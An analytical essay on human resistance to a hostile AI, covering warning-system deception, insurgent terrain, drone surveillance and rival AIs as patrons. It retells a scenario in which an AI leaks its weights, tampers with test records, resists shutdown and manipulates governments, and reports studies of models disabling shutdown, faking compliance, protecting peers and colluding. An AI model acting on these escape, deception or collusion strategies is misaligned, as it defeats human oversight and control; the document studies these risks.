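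The Arms Control Association's *Addressing the Growing Threats Posed by AI in Nuclear Operations* calls the principle of a human in the loop necessary but "woefully insufficient". It may be insufficient against a networked adversary partly because the person who approves a launch relies on computers to know what is happening. On September 26, 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged this a false alarm, partly because the system showed only five missiles and he expected a real attack to involve many more. An AI that wanted him to believe the report could have made the system show hundreds of missiles.

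Better software might reduce such errors. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) presents the case for automation, which is that new weapons leave less time to respond and AI could make early warning more accurate. It also describes VRYAN, a Soviet computer program that estimated the risk of an American first strike. Nobody had tampered with VRYAN, but its bias contributed to a war scare in November 1983, when Moscow put nuclear forces on higher alert during a NATO exercise.

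An adversary that could tamper with a host state's warning system could use the host's nuclear weapons for its own ends. If India and Pakistan were both sheltering people from the AI, it could falsely warn each that the other had launched missiles. Even if humans controlled every launch, the two countries might then fire at each other and destroy both refuges.

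## Whether mountains and open borders would still hide people

Fighters whom no government would protect might still find cover in rough country. Neither the Soviet nor the American army closed the border between Afghanistan and Pakistan, which runs for roughly 2,600 kilometres. Whether similar terrain would hide people from an AI system depends on why human soldiers failed there.

### How the border stayed open

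In 1984 the Soviet Union began Operation Curtain, a campaign of raids and ambushes on caravans carrying weapons into Afghanistan. Grey Dynamics' *The Caravan Hunters* puts the number of supply routes from Pakistan and Iran at about 200, and estimates that closing or closely watching the Pakistani border would have taken 80,000 troops. That was most of the Soviet force in Afghanistan, and it would have put only about 31 soldiers on each kilometre of border. With a third of them on watch at any time, they would have stood about 100 metres apart, in terrain where one ridge can hide a string of mules. The Soviet command assigned two brigades.

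According to Wikipedia's *Operation Curtain*, Soviet special forces intercepted 12 to 15 percent of the caravans between 1984 and 1988. If every trip carried an independent 15 percent risk, a driver had about a 20 percent chance of completing ten trips without an ambush. The supply line could survive because about 85 percent of the caravans got through and the refugee camps in Pakistan could provide new drivers.

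The mountains also hid the fighters themselves. In November 1986 Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev told the Soviet Politburo that temporarily occupying villages achieved little because the insurgents could "just disappear into the hills" (New Statesman, 2009). That year the Afghan government controlled only 8,000 of some 31,000 to 35,000 villages, by its own leader's count (The Moscow Times, 2019). Modern military technology had accomplished very little against small, mobile units, according to a Soviet text quoted by the Council for a Livable World (2009).

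Rough ground and a political barrier both protected bases beside the border. According to Grau and Jalali's *Forbidden Cross-Border Vendetta*, the mujahideen used a base at Krer to resupply fighters across north-eastern Afghanistan, and the Soviet command in Kabul refused to let the local special-forces commander attack it. He wanted revenge for a company he had lost, and Soviet troops eventually struck into Pakistan anyway.

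Local knowledge was a third advantage. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Afghan War* (1988), a reporter who watched insurgents attack an Afghan army garrison in the Keran Valley credited their success to surprise and extraordinarily good intelligence. The garrison's soldiers had heavier equipment but were slow and demoralised.

### What the statistics on mountains show

Fearon and Laitin (2002) argue in *Ethnicity, Insurgency, and Civil War* that insurgents are usually so few that a government could destroy them fairly easily if it knew who and where they were. Rebels therefore have to hide, and villagers must not denounce them, even if they do not sympathise with the rebels. Rebels who know what each household is doing can threaten to punish informers, whereas people in cities can inform anonymously with less risk.

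The published version of the paper tests this theory on civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999. Fearon and Laitin estimate that a country about half covered by mountains, and otherwise typical, had a 13.2 percent chance of a civil war starting within ten years. A similar country without mountains had a 6.5 percent chance. Income mattered more, with an 18 percent chance for a country poorer than nine-tenths of the others and a 1 percent chance for one richer than nine-tenths of them. The link with mountains was weaker for ethnic wars.

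These figures are about how wars start, so they do not show that mountains help insurgents survive or win. Fearon and Laitin also had no direct measure of foreign sanctuary, because it is hard to tell before a war which neighbours would offer it. Many mountain ranges lie along borders, so some of the apparent effect of mountains may come from having a neighbour close by.

Buhaug and Lujala (2005) later questioned the use of national terrain averages in *Accounting for Scale*, because most civil wars occupy a small part of a country, which national figures describe poorly. In their data, wars tended to last longer in countries with rougher terrain overall, but slightly less long where the war zone itself was rough, though the war-zone result could have been due to chance.

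Linke, Witmer and colleagues, in *Mountainous Terrain and Civil Wars*, studied how strongly each side hit back after the other attacked in five wars in the Caucasus. They divided the map into squares of three sizes. With the middle size, each government attack in areas below higher ground led to about 9.5 percent more insurgent violence the next month, while the government showed no clear reaction to insurgent attacks. This insurgent advantage depended a lot on how the map was divided. It disappeared with larger squares and became too uncertain to rely on with smaller ones. It returned with administrative districts, which also showed a large government advantage in areas without higher ground nearby.

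Mountains may also affect wars in ways that have little to do with hiding. Carter, Shaver and Wright (2019), in *Places to hide*, find that up to 40 percent of the effect of rugged terrain on civil war comes from its influence on ethnic politics. Rugged terrain helped distinct ethnic groups survive, and governments often excluded those groups from power. This helps explain why people in the hills rebel, but it would not help them hide from drones.

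Places with the best cover can be hard to live in. In *Rugged Terrain, Forest Coverage, and Insurgency in Myanmar*, Chow and Han found that fighting in Myanmar was rarest where forest was very thin or very dense and most frequent in between. They think rebels look for places with enough cover to offset the army's advantages and enough open land for a long stay. The same reasoning applies to mountains, where the most uniformly rugged areas usually make poor long-term bases.

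### A pursuer that does not run out of soldiers

An AI system with many machines would avoid several of the Soviet army's problems. Its machines would not desert, as Batista's soldiers did in Cuba, and it would not answer to voters. It would probably also speak every local language, whereas Soviet officers relied on interpreters.

The number of drones needed might stop being the main obstacle to watching a border. Suppose the AI wanted to watch a strip 50 kilometres deep along the whole Afghan-Pakistani border, an area of 130,000 square kilometres. If one drone could watch 10 square kilometres, the AI would need 13,000 in the air at once, and 39,000 in all if each spent two hours on the ground for every hour in flight. In *AI 2027*, the robot economy is making a million robots a month by the end of 2028. At that rate, the whole fleet would take little more than a day to build. If each drone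 lasted 500 flying hours, the AI would have to replace about 620 a day.

Watching every mountain range on Earth would be much harder, because mountains cover roughly 33 million square kilometres, about 250 times the area of that strip. On the same assumptions, the AI would need about ten million drones and would wear out nearly five million a month, about five times as many as the factories in the story produce. It would have to search one region after another or accept gaps in its coverage.

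An AI with fewer factories would have more trouble. Buhaug, Gates and Lujala (2009), in *Geography, Rebel Capability, and the Duration of Civil Conflict*, found that civil wars lasted longer when they were fought far from the government's stronghold or along remote borders, partly because armies lose strength as they travel. Machines also need fuel or electricity, spare parts and somewhere to land, and fighters could attack a charging station in a remote valley. An AI that had not yet built its own forces would have to rely on human police and soldiers, and would face the same difficulties that human armies have in remote places.

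Local knowledge might be the easiest advantage for insurgents to lose. If villagers could secretly report a stranger by phone, and the AI could pay them and move them somewhere safe, informing in a mountain village would become as easy as Fearon and Laitin say it is in a city. But many people in poor countries have no phone, and those who do might stay quiet out of fear of an AI that had killed their relatives.

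### What drones and targeting software have missed

The American drone campaign over Pakistan's tribal areas is the closest precedent for a machine search of mountains. It killed many commanders, often after long searches. Jane Mayer reported in the *New Yorker* in 2009 that the CIA needed 14 months and 16 missile strikes to kill Baitullah Mehsud, the leader of the Pakistani Taliban. Those strikes killed between 207 and 321 other people.

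Watching a building for a long time did not always reveal who was inside. In January 2015 an American strike near the Afghan border killed two al-Qaeda hostages, Warren Weinstein and Giovanni Lo Porto. The White House said hundreds of hours of surveillance had given no sign of them. Nobody could reliably count the dead, either. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a British newsroom that tracked the strikes, estimated that they had killed between 424 and 969 civilians.

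The search for Osama bin Laden took almost ten years. The mountains helped him escape in 2001, but for at least the last five years he hid among ordinary people, in a walled house in Abbottabad near Pakistan's main military academy. The CIA found the house by tracing a courier who linked him to the rest of al-Qaeda. Even then, officials' estimates of the chance that he was there ranged from about 40 to 95 percent.

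An AI could follow up far more leads than the CIA, but it would make more mistakes as it checked more people. Suppose a region has 5 million people, 5,000 of them fighters, and a system identifies 99 percent of the fighters but wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else. It would flag 4,950 fighters and 49,950 other people, so only about one in eleven of those flagged would be a fighter. A second check, equally accurate and independent of the first, would cut the number of people wrongly flagged to about 500.

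Real checks are seldom independent, because the same bad information can mislead all of them. The 2026 American and Israeli war on Iran is an example. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Palantir's Maven system helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike in the war killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing American officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence against its software, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026), and the Pentagon had not released its findings by late November.

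An AI at war with people might care less about such errors, since a wrong strike would waste a missile but cause no scandal. If it were willing to kill everyone in a valley, it would not need to tell fighters from farmers. But it would still strike the wrong valley if its information were outdated.

Drones have been far more numerous in the war in Ukraine than they were over Pakistan. President Volodymyr Zelensky said in January 2026 that Ukraine had video of about 820,000 drone hits during 2025. Yet Russian soldiers took more than 4,000 square kilometres that year, often by advancing in twos and threes, sometimes in fog. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of RUSI, a British defence institute, estimated in early 2025 that 60 to 80 percent of Ukraine's small attack drones failed to reach their targets.

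Russia could sustain those losses because it kept sending men, jamming equipment and drones of its own. A band in the mountains would have no such supply. Some Ukrainian infantry stayed in one position for more than a hundred days because walking out was too dangerous. They held on because their side flew in food and ammunition.

### Hiding and resisting

Mullah Omar, the Taliban's founder, hid from the United States from 2001 until he died in 2013, and Washington learned of his death only in 2015. The Dutch journalist Bette Dam concluded that he spent those years in southern Afghanistan, for a time within walking distance of an American base. Afghan officials rejected this and said he had been in Pakistan. If Dam is right, he hid without a foreign host, but he gave up running the war. Other men ran it from Quetta, in Pakistan, where they could meet, raise money and send out orders.

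Bin Laden's case is similar. He was safest when he did least, and the CIA found him by tracking the courier who kept him in touch with al-Qaeda. Resistance requires people to meet, move supplies and attack, all of which make them easier to detect.

The Forest Brothers, partisans in the Baltic states, are a better test of how a whole movement fares without a foreign supplier. After 1944 tens of thousands of Lithuanians, Latvians and Estonians fought Soviet rule from the forests. Much of the rural population supported them, but they received almost nothing from abroad. Britain landed some agents, but Soviet intelligence had penetrated the operation. In March 1949 the Soviet authorities deported more than 90,000 people from the three countries, many from the kind of farming families that had fed the partisans. Organised resistance was largely over by 1953, although a few men stayed hidden for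 decades.

The Soviet government did not have to worry about elections and was willing to punish whole communities, so in those respects it resembles a hostile AI more than the American government does. But it had far worse sensors than such an AI would have. The partisans had forests and sympathetic neighbours and still lost, which suggests that cover without supplies tends to delay defeat rather than prevent it. Other factors also worked against them, including the size of the Soviet army and its familiarity with the region.

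Myanmar's rebels have lasted much longer in forested mountains, some of them since the late 1940s, but they also had neighbours to trade with. Chow and Han describe how Thailand let ethnic armies camp along the frontier and buy weapons and ammunition there, while China supported communist rebels.

### Three hundred people without a supplier

Suppose 300 fighters occupy a mountain range with good cover and get no outside help. Each eats a kilogram of grain a day and starts with 200 rounds of ammunition. They fight once a week and use 3,000 rounds each time. They lose 5 percent of their members a month to death, illness and desertion. The table compares them with the mujahideen.

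| What they need | Where the mujahideen got it | What the band has |
|---|---|---|
| Food | Afghan villages and markets in Pakistan | A need for 110 tonnes of grain a year |
| Ammunition | Caravans from Pakistan | 60,000 rounds, enough for 20 weeks |
| Recruits | Refugee camps | About 162 people left after one year and 88 after two |
| Medical care | Hospitals in and around Peshawar | Whatever its members can do themselves |
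| Information | The ISI, which received American satellite intelligence | What its own scouts can see |

Food would probably be the hardest to replace. At a tonne per hectare, growing 110 tonnes of grain would take more than a square kilometre of fields, which would be visible from the air. Buying or taking grain from farmers would endanger them, as it did in the Baltic.

Rifles might not be scarce, since people around the world own hundreds of millions of them, and the insurgents in Anbar fought for years with what Saddam Hussein's army had left behind. But rifles are of little use against a data centre on another continent. The mujahideen's position improved in 1986 partly because the United States sent them Stinger missiles, which could shoot down helicopters and which mountain villages could not have made themselves.

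The fighters could make their ammunition last 20 months by fighting only once a month, but they would still lose members and need food. If they stopped fighting, their losses would probably fall a lot, and they might survive for years as a small community in hiding, which the AI could ignore.

Mountains also help fighters most when the enemy has to enter them. Soviet troops had to supply garrisons along mountain roads, so the mujahideen could wait for them to come. An AI that kept its factories and data centres on the plains would have no garrisons to supply. To damage it, fighters would have to leave cover and cross open country, where its sensors would work best. An AI that depended on dams, mines or power lines in the mountains would be easier to damage.

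### Whether an AI would bother to look

An AI might leave a few hundred harmless people alone in a remote valley, as AISafety.info's page on survivors suggests. Searching for them would take resources, and 300 people growing their own food could do the AI almost no harm.

Consensus-1, the AI in *AI 2027*, builds around people for about three months before it attacks them. *AI 2027* does not explain why it also sends drones after the few survivors in bunkers and submarines, who could hardly obstruct its factories. Perhaps it expects them to cause trouble later, or perhaps killing them takes almost no effort.

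Watching the mountains would take a smaller share of the AI's output as its industry grew. Building the ten million drones needed to watch every mountain range at once would take ten months at a million a month. If output doubled each year, it would take five months a year later and two and a half months the year after that. Survivors who were safe only because finding them wasn't worth the effort would become less safe every year, even if they did nothing.

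An AI that spared harmless people would have to know who was harmless. It might watch survivors from the air, or punish a whole valley for an attack by a few people. Fighters who sheltered among the survivors would therefore endanger them and give them good reason to drive the fighters out.

Submarines can stay hidden better than almost anything on land, and nuclear-powered ones can make their own air and fresh water. But they have to return to port after about three months because the crew runs out of food.

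## Several rival AI systems as patrons of human groups

Fighters in the mountains need a supplier, and the Afghan mujahideen had one because the Soviet Union and the United States were rivals. Similarly, if several powerful AI systems with different goals existed at once, one of them might arm and shelter people fighting another.

### Three kinds of rivalry

Rival AI systems could back human groups as part of their competition with each other. They could also collude and divide the gains among themselves, or fight each other directly, with people as bystanders.

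Rivalry between AI systems would resemble Pakistan's role in the Soviet-Afghan war only if the systems competed through human groups. Pakistan's government under Zia feared the Soviet Union, could not risk fighting it openly, and had Afghan clients who could hurt it cheaply. An AI patron would likewise need a rival it feared, a reason not to attack that rival itself, and human clients who could do something its own machines could not.

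If the systems colluded, people would be in roughly the same position as under a single adversary. Even if the systems divided the world into zones and a fugitive crossed from one to another, a system that valued the agreement would hand the fugitive back, much as China returns many of the people who flee North Korea.

In a direct war between AI systems, people might be safer for a while because a system losing drones to a rival would have fewer to search valleys with. The fighting would also wreck power stations, ports and farmland, and neither side would have much reason to repair them for people. Being useful to a system would not guarantee people its protection. When Britain and Germany fought over East Africa in the First World War, both used African porters to carry their supplies. Roughly 100,000 porters in British service died, mostly of disease.

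Several systems of similar strength might never exist. Kokotajlo expects power to concentrate early, as companies merge and a six-month lead becomes too large to overcome. Tom Davidson replied to his post that a takeover would depend on physical infrastructure that takes years to build, so a six-month delay seemed fine. Kokotajlo would be more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of the leader. Even then, he thinks at least one of them would need a trustworthy AI, and making it trustworthy would probably set that company back more than three months.

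An AI patron of human fighters would have to be strong enough that its rival could not simply destroy it, and it would have to gain something from helping them. It would not have to be trustworthy or share all their goals, just as Zia backed the Afghans without sharing all of theirs.

### What people could offer a patron

The table lists what a human group could trade for weapons or shelter. The list is based on reasoning, because nobody has tested such a trade.

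| What people could offer | Why an AI system might want it | When the offer would lose its value |
|---|---|---|
| Territory | Sites for data centres, mines and power stations, with a state's army around them | When the AI could seize land without risking a war it might lose |
| Legal standing | Companies, bank accounts and contracts that other people honour | When courts and police no longer restrained the AI |
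| Labour | Building, repairing and guarding its machines | When robots could do this and also build more robots |
| Information on the rival | Access to places cut off from networks, and to people who work for the rival | When the rival no longer depended on people |

Labour would probably lose its value first. In *AI 2027*, an AI that can match the best human programmers appears in March 2027, and factories are producing huge numbers of robots less than two years later. On that schedule, people would stop being useful as workers soon after AI overtook them at programming.

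A resistance movement without a state could not offer an AI patron territory or legal standing, because both depend on a government that others still respect. A country that sheltered the movement could, so the AI would have more reason to court the host than the fighters, as Washington did in the 1980s when it sent weapons for the Afghan resistance through Pakistan's intelligence service.

Information might stay valuable longest. A rival's most important computers would probably have no connection to outside networks, so a hostile AI could not easily enter them without help from someone such as a technician with a key to the building. This suggests that an AI patron would be more interested in people who worked inside the rival's territory than in guerrillas with rifles, whom its own drones could replace. Like spies, and unlike the mujahideen, these people could not retreat to a refuge and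 still be useful.

### An AI looking for shelter

States might also shelter an AI system. In *AI 2027*, American intelligence agencies worry in August 2027 that a rogue AI might escape and ally with a foreign adversary for protection. Nobody knows what a plan to prevent this would look like, though officials agree to prepare an emergency shutdown system for data centres.

The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) describes how such an escape might go. It changes two main assumptions of the group's earlier story. OpenBrain now has two American competitors, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, only a month behind it, and its misaligned system, Agent-4, resists being shut down.

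In September 2027 Agent-4 thinks its makers may discover its aims. It could smuggle out its weights, the numbers that define it, but would then have little computing power, no excuse if caught and no powerful ally. It handles much of OpenBrain's security, so it lets Chinese hackers steal the weights instead. The hackers take them to DeepCent, the leading Chinese company, whose system, Deep-1, is also misaligned. The two systems secretly combine their operations so that neither could seize power without the other.

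In October a whistleblower gives the *New York Times* a memo about Agent-4. The American government has Agent-4 and Elara-3 test each other. Elara-3, built by Elaris Labs, really does serve its makers. Agent-4 has tampered with its records, so human experts find the results ambiguous, but the President orders Agent-4 shut down anyway. DeepCent also freezes its copies, but Agent-4 first sends its weights to cryptocurrency-mining farms and small cloud companies around the world. Agent-4's Chinese partner, now upgraded and called Deep-2, keeps running.

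On November 5 Agent-4 arranges a leak of its weights to public websites and underground forums, so that any government with enough computers can run it. It then contacts political leaders in several dozen countries and tells them that Washington shut it down because it refused to be a tool of American dominance. It admits that they cannot fully trust it, but argues that they should trust the United States even less, because a superintelligent American AI would reduce every other country to a client state. It promises that its hosts can watch everything it does and switch it off. It also mentions personal and political gain to leaders who might be tempted.

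Washington threatens to expel the diplomats of any government that harbours Agent-4 and to restrict its trade. Washington also offers to let countries share 15 percent of America's AI computing power, and use Elara-3 on it, if they allow American inspectors to search their large data centres for Agent-4. The closest allies also get limited votes on the committee that oversees American AI.

The allies and a number of other countries accept. More than a dozen refuse, including Russia, Iran, Brazil, India and Pakistan, but cautiously begin using Agent-4 for minor tasks. Agent-4 then makes itself necessary by secretly helping hackers, terrorists and criminal gangs, while governments that let it assist their police see crime fall sharply. As fear of war grows, many governments let it aim their drones and missiles. Where governments refuse, it hides its own access in their military software.

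On December 4 Iranian drones strike an Elaris data centre in the United Arab Emirates. Russia and China warn that further American progress in AI could justify a nuclear response. The United States destroys much of Iran's drone force but goes no further. Agent-4 and Deep-2 put their chance of taking over the world at only 10 percent and expect Elara-3 to overtake them soon, so they offer to leave Earth alone in return for most of the rest of the universe. Under this settlement, Deep-2 gets the rights to 50 percent of space, Agent-4 gets 25 percent, and Elara-3 keeps the remaining 25 percent for the United States and its allies.

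Elara-3 reports the whole discussion to the White House, which agrees. A public arms-control treaty shuts down about 90 percent of the world's AI computing power for several months, and the three systems design an enforcer, Consensus-1, to uphold both the treaty and the secret bargain. Agent-4 and Deep-2 tell their host governments only about the treaty. In the following decades Elara-3 overthrows the Chinese government and other authoritarian regimes, whose leaders learn too late that the systems they relied on had betrayed them.

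### Why the hosts said yes

In this story, states with their own interests shelter the AI as Pakistan sheltered the Taliban, and Pakistan is itself named as one of the hosts. The earlier rule, that a state shelters insurgents if B > (p × C) + R, describes the contest between Agent-4 and Washington well. Agent-4 raised B, the benefit to the host, by offering technology. Washington raised C with sanctions, p with inspections and R with a share of its computers.

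More than a dozen governments refused the reward because it came from the United States, the power they feared. They would have depended on the United States for every use of Elara-3, and it had not guaranteed them access to later, stronger models.

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, explain why the United States would find it hard to calm such fears by convincing other countries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. The promise would have to hold after the United States had become much stronger, when penalties that look severe today might look trivial. A government's aims can also change, because new people take office or because domination starts to look achievable. Patell and Guest doubt that AI would necessarily give any country a decisive strategic advantage, but other states might act on the fear of one. A government could therefore drive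 its rivals to shelter a fugitive AI without ever planning to dominate them.

Both difficulties also apply to Agent-4's promises. Its hosts could probably have switched it off in mid-November, when it was doing minor tasks, but by December it was aiming weapons for many of them. They had worried about what a stronger United States would do and paid less attention to what Agent-4 would do.

The rivalry gave people on each side somewhere to go for about eight weeks, from November 5, when Agent-4 leaked its weights, to the end of December, by which time the main powers had signed the treaty. Someone fleeing a government that relied on Agent-4 could have gone to an American ally, and an enemy of Washington could have gone to Moscow or Tehran. After the treaty, the three AI systems gave governments everywhere the same advice. The treaty also required heavy surveillance to find hidden data centres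 and laboratories, which would have made fugitives easier to find.

The story is weak evidence that real rivals would settle so fast. In comments AI Futures Project published alongside it, Daniel Kokotajlo calls the events a bit too fast and a bit too optimistic, though he says similar things happen quite often in the group's tabletop exercises. The story's author thinks the deal might just as plausibly have collapsed into world war, and chose the version in which it holds largely because that was easier to model.

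### Who would deal with whom

In the comments under Kokotajlo's repost of Buterin's essay, Lukas Finnveden argued that several misaligned superintelligences would probably be able and willing to overthrow humanity together and divide the spoils. Davidson asked why they would not make a deal with a human group instead. If just one system sided with people, it could expose all the others, and people could openly offer it a reward for doing so.

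Another commenter, GideonF, suggested that one system could offer to use humanity's resources to defeat two others in return for 80 percent of the reachable universe, far more than the third it would get by colluding.

Whether an AI system would do better to collude with the others or inform on them depends on how much people offer it and how likely they are to deliver. Suppose, for illustration, that three colluding systems would succeed 60 percent of the time and share the universe equally, so that each expects 0.6 × 1/3, or 20 percent of it. If people promised one system 80 percent for informing, it would do better to inform if it thought there was more than a 25 percent chance that they would win and keep their promise. If they offered only 5 percent, it would do better to collude even if it trusted them completely.

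Finnveden doubted that humanity would credibly offer a large share. Davidson replied that a small one might be enough for a system that gains less and less from each extra bit of wealth. Suppose such a system would be 90 percent as satisfied with a twentieth of the universe as with a third. It would inform if it put the chance of getting its share above 0.6/0.9, or 67 percent. People could then offer much less, though the AI would need more confidence that they would deliver.

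The chance that collusion succeeds matters even more. If that chance were 10 percent, as Agent-4 and Deep-2 estimated, the same system would inform as long as it thought it had more than an 11 percent chance of being paid. Offers from people would therefore work best early, while the AI systems were still likely to lose.

Davidson thought people had an advantage in making believable promises because they have courts and laws they intend to keep. A system plotting to seize power already plans to lie and break the law, so its fellow plotters have little reason to believe it. He compared them to revolutionaries, who often turn on each other after they win. Finnveden answered that the systems could avoid relying on promises by arranging for each to keep some bargaining power after the takeover. Agent-4 and Deep-2 do this by making themselves dependent on each other.

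Finnveden also thought that people would probably fail to make a good offer even if it would save them. Davidson conceded that very capable systems would eventually become good at making deals while people might not, but he pointed out that a few people could make an offer without everyone's agreement. Finnveden doubted that a small group could offer much without a government behind it, because others could reverse any legal rights the group granted. He allowed that an AI with modest wants might settle for a large bitcoin wallet.

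A resistance movement that lost every host state would therefore lose its refuge and most of what it could offer an AI that was thinking of changing sides.

Thane Ruthenis thought people could not enforce a deal with a superintelligence and expected it to betray them once they stopped being useful. He thought even a tool with a mathematical proof would not help, because the system could exploit errors in the software that checks proofs or in people's understanding of what the tool does. Finnveden added that people might be unable to judge an informer's evidence. In the AI Futures story, Elara-3 tells the truth about Agent-4, but the experts still disagree. Davidson thought some evidence would be clear enough, such as a system's attempt to copy itself out of its data centre.

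Ruthenis's argument is stronger against deals that reward people after a war than against patronage during one. The mujahideen could fire the Stinger missiles the United States sent them without trusting its intentions. If an AI system delivered weapons, food or warnings in advance, people could likewise use them before any betrayal, though the system might be able to disable weapons that ran its software.

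Each additional AI system would be another possible informer. If each had an independent 10 percent chance of informing on the others, the chance that at least one would is 27 percent with three systems and 65 percent with ten. If they all reasoned alike, the chance would stay at 10 percent regardless of their number.

### Whether systems from different companies behave alike

In the same comments, Abram Demski doubted that more companies would mean more varied AI, because even hundreds of them would train their systems with similar methods and data. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), which compared more than 350 models, offers some support. On one set of four-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time. If they had picked at random among the three wrong answers, they would have agreed only a third of the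 time. The more accurate the models were, the more their mistakes coincided.

Two AI systems that misjudge the same chemistry question might still have different goals and be enemies. But they might also misjudge a war in the same way, and so reach the same conclusion about whether to betray their partners.

Keppo, Li and colleagues tested cooperation more directly in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026). They had copies of DeepSeek-R1, an openly available Chinese model, act as sellers who repeatedly set prices in one market. They gave each seller data on its own price, sales and profit but not the formula linking prices to demand. They made sellers more or less patient by instructing them to maximise profit over a longer or shorter period. They took prices above the level that ordinary competition would produce as a sign of collusion.

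| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient sellers | 22 percent |
| One patient, one impatient | 10 percent |
| One with more market data than the other | 7 percent |
| One patient seller and one much simpler learning program | 2 to 8 percent |
| A larger and a smaller model, both patient | 21 percent |
| Three patient sellers | 36 percent |
| Four patient sellers | 11 percent |
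| Five patient sellers | 3 percent |

A gap in size between the models barely weakened collusion, because the larger one set the price and the smaller one followed. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes a weaker AI would turn against a stronger one out of fear. Differences in patience and information did weaken collusion. An AI that expected people to shut it down soon would be impatient, so it might be more willing to betray its partners, although Agent-4 responded to the same threat by looking for a partner.

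Collusion did not fall steadily as the number of sellers rose. Three sellers kept prices higher than two did, and collusion nearly vanished only with five. If the same were true of AI systems in a conflict, a world with three leading systems would be little safer than a world with two. But the sellers could signal to each other only through their prices, while AI systems planning a takeover could probably talk, and they would be dividing far more than the profits of a small market.

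*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) recommends using models from different developers and regularly replacing some of them, because newcomers have not learned to cooperate with the others. A government could do this with the AI in its armed forces, but the systems would also work together less smoothly on legitimate tasks.

*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* found a different obstacle to an alliance between people and an AI, which is that the AI may protect other AIs. The researchers tested eight models from several developers, including GPT 5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.1. They told each model about its past dealings with another AI and never asked it to protect that AI. Toback (2026) describes one of the tests in *I'm Sorry Hal, I Can't Say That*. A fictional company told Gemini 3 Pro to decommission a server, which would have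 shut down the other AI.

All eight models sometimes protected the other system. They introduced errors into their answers, disabled shutdown programs, pretended to comply or tried to copy the other model's weights to safety. They did this more often when the other system had been cooperative, but also when they recognised it as uncooperative. The rate reached 99 percent in the most extreme case.

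The researchers do not know why. Fortune (2026) reports that they suggested the models might be copying human loyalty from their training data, or might have "a general aversion to causing perceived harm to other agents" or something like solidarity among AIs. An AI with such solidarity would be a poor patron for people who wanted to destroy another AI. An aversion to harming any agent might protect people too.

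These tests come close to the choice a patron would face, because the model had to pick between a human order and another AI. But the people offered the model nothing for obeying, and the other AI did not threaten it. A system with a rival that might destroy it would have a much stronger reason to side with people.

Loyalty may also depend on who made the other system. Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026), in *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, observed five models from different developers in seven settings where one could help or harm another. Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro treated models from their own family better than outsiders. Opus 4.8 was also more considerate when helping required little sacrifice, when the other model was larger and when the other expressed more distress. Cassel and colleagues measured only apparent concern, since the models may have had other reasons for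 behaving this way. If the pattern holds for later systems, AIs from different companies would stick together less reliably than copies of one AI, which is what a human group looking for a patron would want. But if AIs become less considerate as helping requires more sacrifice, their consideration might not last through a war.

Even copies of one model can fight. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) reported coordination failures, collusion and sabotage in groups of Claude agents. Machine's *Anthropic agents launch "turf wars" and get locked into "conflict loops"* (2026) describes one case. Several agents sharing a computer system were each told to rewrite the same program in a different programming language, but were not told about one another. Within four hours of noticing one another, they decided that the others were interfering on purpose and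 began to shut down each other's processes.

The agents fought because people had given them incompatible jobs. Copies of a misaligned system might share one goal of their own and have no such reason to fight. Even agents with separate tasks can join forces. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents in the company's security tests that July found ways to communicate without permission, shared discoveries and divided up work. Some set their own tasks aside to help the group. i24NEWS's *AI agents are learning to work together* (2026) reports that METR, an independent evaluator, has also documented agents that gave up their own chance of success to help the group.

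The cooperation at OpenAI was clumsy, with agents blocking one another's work and ignoring requests to pause. Models from different companies have similar trouble. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai et al., 2026) tested models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba on everyday tasks in four simulated settings, such as sharing a budget or ordering food for a group. In every setting, the group did worse when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everyone. Some agents overrode other users' requests, and some stalled as teams grew. These are mostly failures of skill, which better systems may outgrow, so they give little reason to expect lasting conflict between superintelligent systems.

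### When the patron settles

Patrons drop clients when they get what they want by other means, as the Shah of Iran dropped the Iraqi Kurds in 1975. In the Afghan war, the patrons withdrew more slowly. Pakistan promised in the Geneva accords of April 1988 to stop helping the mujahideen, but kept supplying them. In September 1991, Washington and Moscow agreed to stop arming both sides from the start of 1992. The government in Kabul, which had depended on Soviet supplies, fell that April. The mujahideen parties did better because they had stockpiles and other sponsors, but they soon turned on each other.

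An AI patron would have the same reasons to settle. Suppose control of the world is worth 100 to it, it has a 30 percent chance of winning, and it would suffer losses of 10 in the war. Fighting on is worth 30 − 10 = 20, so it should accept any settlement worth more than 20. If human allies raise its chance of winning to 45 percent, fighting on is worth 35, and the rival has to offer more than that to end the war. The humans' help would then improve the settlement by at least 15 for their patron, but the settlement need not give them any of that gain.

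A settlement between AI systems might also last longer than one between human rulers. The Kurds got Iranian help again after Saddam Hussein tore up his agreement with Iran in 1980. Human rulers cannot bind their successors, so a client that survives long enough may see the old quarrel resume. The AI systems in the AI Futures story try to prevent this by building Consensus-1, an enforcer stronger than any of them. If that is possible, a human group abandoned by its patron would gain nothing by waiting for a new war. But the systems in the story are not entirely sure that they have built their bargain into Consensus-1, and if they had failed, they might have needed human allies again.

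Human clients could ask for help that the patron could not take back. Patell and Guest use the term "foreclosure guarantees" for steps that would make it difficult or impossible for the United States to crush other countries even if it wanted to. For human fighters, the equivalent might be weapons without the patron's software, or control of power stations that its data centres needed. A patron would be reluctant to grant these, since its clients could also use them against it.

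A promise may be useful even if it will not last. Patell and Guest note that reassurance only needs to hold until the balance of power changes. A human group that expected to have a trustworthy AI of its own within two years might reasonably accept help from a patron, even if it expected that patron to betray it in five.

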